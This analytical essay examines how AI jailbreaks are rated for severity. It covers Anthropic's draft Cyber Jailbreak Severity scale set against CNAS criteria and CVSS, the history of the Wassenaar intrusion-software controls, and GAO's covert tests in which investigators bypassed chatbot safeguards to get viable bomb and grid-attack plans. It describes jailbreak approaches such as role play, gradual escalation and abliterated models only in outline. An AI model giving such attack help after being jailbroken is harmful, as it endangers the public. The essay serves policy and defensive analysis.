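In June 2026 Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor while officials treated it as a threat to national security, and the two sides had no common scale for rating its severity. CNAS published a proposed set of criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Four days later Anthropic outlined a different set, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and released the details in early July. Its draft resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security staff have used for two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software. CVSS has well-documented problems, and a jailbreak scale could share several of them.

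### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The scale covers only hacking, so a jailbreak that extracted help with biological weapons would need a different scale.

The reviewer first scores capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, such as scanners, public attack kits and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds up specialists, and that would do severe damage if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker still needs an expert to check it, for example to pick out the few real flaws from a list of fifty. If capability gain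 scores zero, the review stops and the finding is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other features.

If there is some gain, the reviewer then scores breadth, which is the number of targets, tasks or kinds of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization measures how little effort someone who knows a jailbreak technique needs to run an attack with it. A jailbreak that works on the first prompt scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Anthropic counts skill at handling language models under ease of weaponization and hacking expertise under capability gain.

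The last axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

The reviewer then adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, so a jailbreak with a modest capability gain can still get a serious rating if it is broad, easy to use and public. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's own examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection (slipping commands to a database through a web form), like those in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

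Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has produced something bad enough to matter by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed one.

Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how to respond. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft on its page on 28 November 2026.

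### How a rating can fall without a repair

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do on the day of the rating. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then, so the gain would have been large and the scoring would have continued. If the technique found nothing else, it would have scored 0 for breadth, and the total might have understated the danger. The reviewer could then have raised the level because the output was a new critical flaw in widely used software.

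If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, the model has done the same thing as in the earlier case. But every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0.

A CJS level therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools the reviewer compared. The level can fall without any repair to the model, because rivals have released stronger ones. This is sensible for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it works less well for a government. If several companies sell models that will help with the same attack, each can truthfully report that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing.

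### Amazon's finding, scored twice

According to Anthropic's comparison, weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of an exploit. A reviewer who accepts this scores capability gain at zero, which ends the scoring and makes Amazon's finding CJS-0, however easily the researchers obtained it.

An official could reject the comparison because Amazon used only known and planted flaws. If the same rewording gets Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss, the capability gain is above zero and could be as high as 4.

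The reviewer would then have to score the other axes. Breadth would probably be above zero, since the technique worked on several flaws. Ease of weaponization is harder to judge, because the rewording was simple but the researchers needed several further steps, partly by hand, to produce working scripts. The draft's wording could justify scoring discoverability at 0, because Amazon had not published the technique, or giving it the full score, because programmers type "fix this code" every day and the technique was therefore effectively public. The finding would score above CJS-0, possibly far above it.

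Both sides could therefore accept every rule of the scale and every fact in Amazon's report and still give very different ratings, because they disagree about the baseline for measuring capability gain. In June, Anthropic put much of its effort into arguing that the jailbreak was narrow. That argument concerns breadth, which a reviewer using Anthropic's own scale considers only after deciding that there is some gain.

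### CNAS's axes and process

CNAS also proposes four axes, and three of them roughly match Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain, measured against existing tools | Unlocks, from mild or already available help to severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| How much does the technique work on? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, from one prompt to many prompts across several fields |
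| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt |
| How do the scores combine? | Sum, with a stop at zero | No formula |

Depth is a useful addition now that models carry out long tasks as agents. CNAS reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. A reviewer using the CJS scale could record that extension only indirectly, for instance as greater breadth.

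Without a formula, officials would have to weigh four separate judgements, and two officials might weigh them differently. But they would see if a jailbreak had spread widely and released only mild content, which a single total can hide. The axes would not have prevented the argument over Amazon's finding, because the lowest level of "unlocks" includes capabilities that are already available, and the same dispute about weaker models would have come up there.

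CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to settle such disputes through a standing process for jailbreak reports. Officials would reproduce the attack and variants of it, test it against other companies' models, rate its severity, share the results across the government and decide what to make public. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The response would depend on the rating and could extend beyond the model. If a jailbreak made certain cyberattacks easier, for example, the government could help the likely targets strengthen their systems.

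In June, such a process could have independently checked both Amazon's technique and Anthropic's comparison. But tests take time, and the briefing includes no rule for what should happen to a model in the meantime.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) offers a more specific test for deciding what to publish. Officials could ask whether a publication only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. The benchmark also recommends considering whether the attack works on other systems and whether anyone can patch the weakness. Nobody can centrally patch an open model that people have already downloaded, so publishing an attack on one may do lasting damage.

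### CVSS and how agencies used it

The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council introduced the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in 2004. A year later, it asked the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to maintain the system, according to The Daily Swig's *Behind the scenes at the world’s most popular security vulnerability scoring system*. CVSS gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above count as critical.

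In version 3.1, from 2019, a scorer answers eight questions about the flaw, and each answer has a fixed weight. One question, called scope, is whether the damage can spread beyond the part of the system that the flawed component controls. If it can't, the score for a flaw that does any damage is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out this formula and its predecessors. *C*, *I* and *A* are the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The other letters stand for the attacker's route in, the complexity of the attack, the privileges the attacker needs and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link.

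A flaw scores 9.8, or critical, if it gives total control and anyone can easily exploit it over the internet, without logging in and without a victim's help. The first part of the formula comes to 5.87 and the second to 3.89. If a victim has to click a link, the second part falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8, or high.

That single answer used to change how long federal agencies had to fix a flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a different body from CAISI, sets security rules for civilian federal agencies. Its *BOD 19-02* required them to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. CISA acknowledged in its guidance that the basic CVSS score alone was "insufficient to drive prioritization".

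CISA dropped the requirement on 10 June 2026, two days before the order against Fable 5. CISA (2026) now has agencies consider whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check for intruders, while some low-risk flaws can wait until a system's next major upgrade. The new deadlines bind agencies in every case from about 7 December 2026.

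### Which criticisms of CVSS carry over

Critics most often complain that people treat a severity score as a measure of risk. The US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes CVSS scores, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", but organisations have long used it to decide which flaws to fix first. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study of about 132,000 scored flaws that found no clear correlation between their severity and the predicted likelihood that someone would exploit them.

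The CJS scale is better in this respect, because ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how soon an attack might happen. But it has no axis for whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Anthropic clearly thinks this matters, since its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks. CISA made known exploitation one of its four factors, and a revised CJS scale could add it too.

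CVSS scores also depend on who gives them and when. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw. The users disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of those users gave different severity ratings. The researchers linked the errors more closely to problems with CVSS's questions than to the scorers' experience, which suggests more training would not solve the problem. Most participants (85%) found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still considered it useful.

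This criticism probably applies fully here too. Phrases such as "domain-expert-level" leave a lot to the reviewer's judgment, and Amazon's technique could get either the lowest or the highest score for discoverability. Anthropic could find out how bad the problem is by having reviewers at several organisations independently score the same jailbreaks.

Wunder and colleagues recount that critics have also complained that nobody justified the CVSS formula with theory or evidence. Adding up the CJS axes needs justification too. Addition makes sense if each step on an axis multiplies the danger, and Anthropic describes its levels as "logarithmic in spirit", but it offers no data showing that a step in discoverability matters as much as a step in capability gain. Researchers can test parts of such a scale. *CyberDualEval* (2026) grades requests on four levels by how much work would remain to turn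 the model's answer into an attack, and reports that the grades correlate with weaponization.

A basic CVSS score also leaves out where the flawed software is running, and the CJS scale has the same gap. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, points out that the same technique can be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in an agent that controls a company's live systems. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) partly fills this gap with a scale that grades the worst action an agent took. The scale runs from doing only what the user asked, or refusing the attacker's instruction, to actions such as sending private content to an outside address and then deleting the record. With one defence in the study, the attack success rate was zero, but the agent still took a harmful action outside its proper scope. Such a scale suits investigations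 after an incident, but it can't rate a technique that nobody has yet used against a real system.

Rival scales would create a further problem because they could rank the same flaws differently. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied CVSS and three other scoring systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. According to Hellsten and colleagues, only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. One of the four, EPSS, predicts the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that attackers exploited had reached a predicted chance of 50% beforehand, so replacing severity ratings with forecasts would not easily solve the problem either.

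Jailbreak scales already differ in a similar way. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. The score does not depend on whether other tools already give the same help. A jailbreak that extracts dangerous but widely available information could therefore score well above zero on this scale but be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's. An official who sees only the two ratings might think one is a mistake.

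### Whether a developer should score its own model

Resilient Cyber warns that people will doubt a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. A developer might score its own failures too low. Evidence from ordinary software shows at least that scores depend on who assigns them. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared the CVSS scores of vendors, researchers and others with those in the national database. Of these organisations, 73% differed from the database on one or more of the eight CVSS questions for at least half of the flaws both had scored. How often the scores differed, and in which direction, varied significantly with the type of organisation.

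An AI developer has more reason to understate the severity of a jailbreak than a software vendor has to understate the severity of a flaw. A high score for a software flaw mainly prompts customers to install an update quickly. A high CJS level could lead a government to take the developer's best model off the market, as the Commerce Department did in June without any agreed scale. Vendors' scores for software flaws are therefore weak evidence of how AI developers would score jailbreaks.

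The rule against lowering a CJS level prevents a developer from negotiating a rating down after scoring, but it doesn't stop the developer from influencing the score for capability gain. A developer that picks a generous set of comparison tools, or tests only easy targets, can end the scoring at zero before a total is calculated.

Developers have to be involved in rating jailbreaks because they know their safeguards best and can see from their records how many attempts a technique needed. The work could be divided as it is for software vulnerabilities, where the national database can publish its own score beside the vendor's and anyone can see where they differ. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would rather move the whole scale to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System is at version 0.8, and its founding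 members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The newsletter's author is also a founding member, and so has a stake in that choice.

Moving the scale to OWASP would not decide who tests a particular jailbreak. The capability gain score most needs an outside tester, because it can end the process by itself and the developer has the most to gain from a zero. CAISI could test it if it had early access to the model and its safeguards, which Anthropic promised on 30 June, and could run the same requests on other companies' models.

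## Export rules for hacking tools, 2013 to 2017

In May 2015, eleven years before the Fable 5 order, the US Commerce Department proposed export rules for hacking tools. The draft would also have covered much of the everyday work of people who find and fix security flaws. Researchers and companies objected, and the department shelved it. Two security specialists then joined the US delegation that negotiated changes to the underlying international text. One of them, Katie Moussouris, reviewed Amazon's jailbreak report in 2026.

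### What the control was for

The text came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on which weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) require an export licence. In 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union. Members change the lists by consensus, and each country then writes the changes into its own rules.

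After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance systems. Anderson (2015) describes this evidence in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar*, a joint submission with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups. Britain and France each proposed a new export control, according to IFEX, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted both in December 2013. The French control covered systems that monitor internet traffic. The British one covered "intrusion software" and was the subject of almost all the later argument.

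Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional hearing in January 2016 that the export rules were aimed at Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France (House Oversight Committee transcript, *Wassenaar*, 2016). Documents leaked in July 2015 had listed Ethiopia, Bahrain and Sudan among Hacking Team's customers.

Software had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. It had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program would run instructions from outside.

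The new entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) cover the systems and software that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software. Another entry, 4.E.1.c, covers the "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" mostly means know-how. The members chose not to control intrusion software itself because, Wolf explained, many people have it on their phones without knowing it, and a direct control could have made them liable.

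### How the wording reached ordinary research

The definition of intrusion software describes what code does, and an attacker's code often does the same thing as a tester's. A researcher who reports a flaw usually has to prove that it matters. On a Windows computer, the customary proof is a small program, called a proof-of-concept exploit, that makes the flawed software open the Calculator. This alters the software's standard execution path, so if the exploit also gets past the computer's built-in protections, it meets the definition. Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College pointed out in his public comment (Bratus, 2015) that software makers care most about the flaws that people can still exploit despite those protections.

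Suppose a US researcher finds an unknown flaw in a German company's smart electricity meter and writes an exploit that defeats the meter's protections. Under guidance that Commerce issued soon after its 2015 draft, the researcher could have sent the company the exploit and a description of the flaw and its causes without a licence. The researcher would have needed a licence to explain privately how to make the exploit work reliably, but not to post the same explanation online, because export rules do not cover published information. Publishing the explanation, where criminals could read it, would therefore have been easier than sending it to the company that could repair the meter.

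Under the deemed export rule, researchers would also have needed a licence to give that explanation to foreign graduate students in their own laboratories, such as those Bratus supervised.

Commerce's guidance assumed that researchers mainly exchange samples of malicious code, so leaving samples uncontrolled would protect researchers. Bratus called this assumption factually wrong. Researchers also need to explain to each other why an attack works so they can defend against a whole class of attacks. He also doubted that anyone could separate the cause of a flaw, which the guidance did not control, from the means of exploiting it. If the flaw was previously unknown, a detailed account of its cause makes an exploit possible.

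The entry on systems and software also created problems. Antivirus companies run captured malicious programs inside a sealed test environment, or sandbox, to see what the programs do. Bratus read the control as covering sandboxes, because they have to communicate with intrusion software, and also training courses in which students attack deliberately weak software.

### The 2015 draft and the objections

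Wolf testified that his staff became worried about the scope while writing the US rule. The technology control in particular looked far broader than Commerce and its technical advisory committees had first understood. The department normally issues Wassenaar changes as final rules, but this time it published a proposal and asked for comments, a step Wolf called unprecedented.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence to export hacking tools anywhere except Canada. It explicitly covered products for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with its owner's permission, and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Officials would have refused a licence by default for anything that had or supported "zero-day exploit" capabilities, which attack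 a flaw its maker does not yet know about. But finding such flaws before criminals do is a large part of a security researcher's job. The draft did ask companies whether and how it would harm their legitimate vulnerability research.

Commerce received more than 260 comments, nearly all negative. It later summarised the main complaints in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Commenters thought the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. They expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and many warned that the control on know-how could cripple research.

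Many technical people already distrusted export controls because of the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Companies often sold weaker versions abroad, and some products still supported the weak modes long after the government began relaxing most of the limits in 1999. In a letter with other groups, Privacy International (2017) blamed the controls for vulnerabilities still present in products, including DROWN, disclosed in 2016, which could let attackers read encrypted web traffic. The letter also argued that the controls had failed because equivalent encryption software was freely available. Anthropic made a similar argument about other AI models in June 2026.

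People inside the government also objected to the draft. In December 2015, 125 members of Congress joined their colleagues Michael McCaul and Jim Langevin in a letter of concern to the White House. At the January 2016 hearing, Phyllis Schneck of the Department of Homeland Security, which helps organisations respond to cyberattacks, said the agencies should re-examine the merits of the rule. Wolf told the hearing that the next step would not be a final rule.

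The proposal never took effect. Hinck (2018) writes in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that Commerce withdrew it, while the department says that the United States "decided against amending" it and went back to Wassenaar to change the text.

### Going back to Wassenaar

If the United States had not implemented the software control, it could have weakened much more important agreements. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department, which leads the US delegation, told the hearing that other countries keep their export commitments partly because the United States keeps its own, including those on nuclear and chemical weapons.

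In *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, Langevin (2016) told the House on 29 February that the administration would renegotiate the controls. Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote in a letter on the decision, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), that the United States had proposed eliminating the control on technology for developing intrusion software.

Moussouris had told SC Media that the control was a "dragnet" and that she wanted it removed. From June 2016, she and Iain Mulholland, a vice-president of the software company VMware who had testified at the hearing, took part in the expert meetings. They advised on how people report vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, and helped rewrite the text. Neither represented a government department.

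The first round of talks failed in December 2016, when the US team could not persuade the other 40 member countries to accept narrower language. In February 2017, seven House members from both parties urged the new Trump administration to keep trying, according to the trade group BSA (2017). The member countries agreed to a revision that December.

The revision, listed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017), exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and defines both terms. The researcher with the smart meter could now send the company the full explanation. The members also exempted software that only provides basic updates. The old text covered software for operating or communicating with intrusion software. The new text refers instead to "command and control" of intrusion software, which more closely describes what Hacking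 Team sold.

The definition of intrusion software stayed the same. The exemptions for disclosure and incident response apply only to technology, so a company selling a penetration-testing product could not rely on them. Symantec, a large security company, welcomed the changes but told CyberScoop that the definition remained far too broad (*The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*).

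### What persuaded the other governments

The public comments largely explain why the US government changed its position, but they explain less about the other governments, most of which had already put the control into force. Moussouris told CyberScoop that "very specific, technical and real examples" convinced the delegates. One was the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which a self-spreading program locked computers around the world. People fighting such an attack send each other the attackers' technology across borders, and she argued that the resulting license requests would overwhelm any licensing system. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, she also gave the example of defenders sharing control software while they take down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

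The exemptions depend on why someone is sharing the technology. Arms control officials dislike that kind of rule because an exporter can lie about the purpose. The 2017 text includes a note that preserves governments' right to check compliance, which probably made the exemptions easier to accept.

Moussouris is the main source for this account and contributed to the success, so it warrants some caution. She and Mulholland were already advising the delegation when the talks failed in 2016, so expert advice alone was not enough. The WannaCry attack happened between the two votes and may have made the argument more convincing. The final text also required a smaller concession from the other governments than Pritzker's proposal, because it kept the technology control and added exceptions.

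Still, her explanation fits the problem, because officials had misunderstood what researchers send each other. A scenario that follows one message from sender to recipient can correct that misunderstanding better than a general complaint that the rules are too broad. The scenarios also needed people who could turn them into legal text. Moussouris estimated that 90% of the work was negotiating definitions, because countries disagreed even about whether "technology" includes software.

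### The case that the control was sound

Van Diepen conceded that the US draft had "missed the mark", but he defended the control itself. He told the hearing that most other Wassenaar members had applied it for over a year "without apparent controversy". It was also on the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, which left each government considerable freedom in issuing licences. On this view, Commerce could have solved most of the problem by writing generous exceptions into the US rules.

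The human rights groups partly agreed with Van Diepen. In their joint comment, Anderson and the other signatories argued that a narrow rule was possible, with the technology control applying only to transfers to government users or for military or police purposes. Hinck's account also supports Van Diepen. Hinck describes how Commerce added to the trouble by removing exemptions for commercially available products and offering none for research.

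Some of the objections were overstated. CyberScoop reported that the rules would have "outlawed" much of the industry's daily business, but an export control requires a licence rather than imposing a ban. Moussouris said that even a white paper describing an intrusion technique would have needed a licence, although in the United States it would not have needed one if the author published it. After joining the delegation, she said at a conference that the situation was less dire than outsiders believed, as Yang reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Software Export Controls*.

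The lack of controversy that Van Diepen cited could mean that officials licensed research generously, but it could also mean that researchers avoided work that might need a licence. Moussouris said that uncertainty about the 2013 text had caused "self-censorship" even in the United States, where it was not in force. Neither Van Diepen nor Moussouris offered figures. Bratus's point about sandboxes also applied to the Wassenaar wording itself, so better US drafting could have reduced the problem but not removed it.

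The control may also have achieved little against the companies it was meant for. The European Union applied it from 2015, but Hinck reports continuing revelations of European firms selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. The aim was reasonable and the objections to the wording were mostly right, though some people exaggerated the consequences.

### The rule the United States adopted

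Commerce published a new rule in October 2021 that took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022). That May, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision, the department revised the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022).

The 2021 rule includes the 2017 exemptions and adds a licence exception that lets companies send the controlled tools to most countries. The exception has tighter limits for government buyers in many countries, which is close to what the human rights groups asked for in 2015. Exporters also cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. The 2013 definition had no such test, so it covered tools in the same way whether the user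 was a hired tester or an intruder.

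## The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

According to Moussouris, concrete examples persuaded the negotiators who revised the hacking-tool controls in 2017. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) gave the US Congress a concrete example too. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and got four popular chatbots to help plan attacks in the United States.

GAO is part of the legislative branch. It carries out investigations requested by members and committees of Congress, usually into how well federal programmes work, and reports back to them. It can't force an agency or a company to follow its advice, but it is nonpartisan and does not answer to the president, so both parties use its findings. Secretly testing commercial products was unusual for GAO, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) points out.

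### The two-page explainer

In December 2025 a GAO science team published a short briefing for legislators on the malicious use of generative AI. The team wrote that attackers have many effective techniques, that safeguards need constant and expensive upkeep, and that policymakers struggle to keep pace. It described techniques such as asking a model to play a role or leading it towards harmful content in small, innocent-looking steps. It explained that these work because generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions". This explanation is accurate, and legislators can follow it without a technical background.

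The briefing's evidence was thinner. It cited researchers who "claimed" to have got past a new system's safeguards a day after its release, and a study that found AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95%. It gave legislators no information on how often attacks succeed, or how much a chatbot adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere. It listed weapons advice, deepfakes and biased answers as harms without ranking them, and it left out the downside of blocking harmless requests.

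The briefing ended with questions for policymakers, such as whether better benchmarks or auditing tools would help, but proposed no answers. GAO labelled it "not an audit product".

### How the investigators ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and damage the economy. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. GAO released the results on 18 November.

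For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO talked to experts and chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 based on usage statistics (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The report labels the platforms A to D and does not reveal which is which.

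The companies did not know about the tests. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as people who knew little about AI. They began with prompts prepared from NIST documents, academic studies and the work of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Those prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, adapting each request to the previous answer, and succeeded with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO withheld the techniques and the prompts.

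Each test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it had produced none. Every platform produced a plan in under 12 hours.

The safeguards reacted in each test by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but some reacted too late to keep the information from the investigators. One company suspended the account only after the testing had ended. At least one other platform deleted part of a conversation afterwards, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A late reaction could still help against a real attacker if the company also warned the police, because the attacker would still have to carry out the plan. GAO's tests did not go beyond planning, so they provide little evidence about whether such warnings would work.

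### Whether the plans would have worked

The investigators checked the plans without building a device or attacking anything. They worked out with experts which parts they could check safely, then did research, visited the suggested places and interviewed specialists. One specialist was the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

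The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro reports that one platform put roads in the wrong place, and elsewhere the investigators found high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. Such errors would hinder an attacker who relied entirely on the chatbot, but anyone who visited the site, as the investigators did, could notice them.

GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). This is a judgement about the instructions. An attack's success also depends on things like the police and the weather. GAO did not test every step.

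Even with these limits, the expert checks are the best part of the study. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, so a tester who checks only whether the model answered may count a confident but wrong answer as a success. House members had seen a demonstration with that weakness in April 2026, when researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre let them question models without safeguards. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that the models had answered even when asked how to make a nuclear bomb, according to *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a Politico article reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security. The article does not mention anyone checking whether the answers were right.

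### What the chatbots added

GAO's main claim is that the chatbots saved time. On its web page for the report, GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots combined it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

GAO measured only the hours, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. The companies objected that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). GAO's summary of its method describes no such comparison.

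A better test would give the same task to two groups of similar skill, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the chatbot group needed ten hours, GAO's claim would be about right if the search engine group needed two hundred, but the chatbots would have added little if it needed only fifteen.

GAO's estimate is plausible. Collecting scattered facts and fitting them together takes time and some expertise, and a chatbot can do much of that work and answer follow-up questions. But GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators pretended to know little about AI, but they had prepared using published research on attacks. A real beginner might have taken longer or given up after the first refusals.

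Besides using a search engine, an attacker could avoid having to jailbreak ChatGPT by getting hold of an "abliterated" model, in which someone has disabled the mechanism that makes the model refuse. The April demonstration included such models. The researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

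Stronger safeguards on the four big chatbots would then prevent fewer attacks, unless those chatbots write much better plans than the abliterated models do. Neither the House demonstration nor GAO's tests established whether they do. In June, Anthropic and the government had argued over a similar comparison, about what Fable 5 added beyond what other models offered.

### What four tests can show

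GAO tested each platform once, and Walsh said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample". The results table lists yes or no for each platform and gives no attack success rate.

One success proves that something is possible, but four out of four is also strong evidence that success wasn't rare. If the tests were independent and testers like these succeeded only one time in ten, the chance of four successes would be 1 in 10,000. If they succeeded half the time, the chance would be 1 in 16, which is not very unusual. The tests therefore can't distinguish products that fail half the time from products that always fail.

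They reveal even less about any single product. When the technology company Cisco tested 15 models on questions about biological weapons, its success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, The Next Web reports. GAO made only one attempt per model, so a model at either end of that range would get the same "yes" if that attempt succeeded. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and counted how often ten chatbots helped plan violence. Eight did so in more than half of their responses, according to GMA's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Repeated tests like these are much better suited to comparing products. Anthropic disputed GAO's comparison of the platforms, and one test of each is too few to rank them.

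According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and told GAO that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of 0.9%, but a user who keeps trying can succeed even when single attempts rarely work.

Counting bad responses can also miss the danger, because a user can assemble a plan from many answers that each look acceptable. GAO found that the chatbots had combined known information. One of the companies told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third were steered towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but the investigators had still got what they were looking for. The rate of bad responses can help a developer find weak spots, but legislators mainly need to know whether a persistent user ends up with a usable plan.

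### Whether the safeguards failed

GAO's written summary says that its prompts "triggered" the safeguards and that it "was able to circumvent" them. Many headlines were blunter. Raw Story wrote that "guardrails fail", and the summary line of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) said that the guardrails "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing detailed plans. ABC News wrote "despite safeguards", which is closer to GAO's wording.

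The stronger version came from Walsh, not from journalists. In a video that GAO released with the report, he said that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them" and that "those safeguards didn't work". He was right in the most important sense, because the safeguards were meant to prevent this kind of help and the investigators got it anyway.

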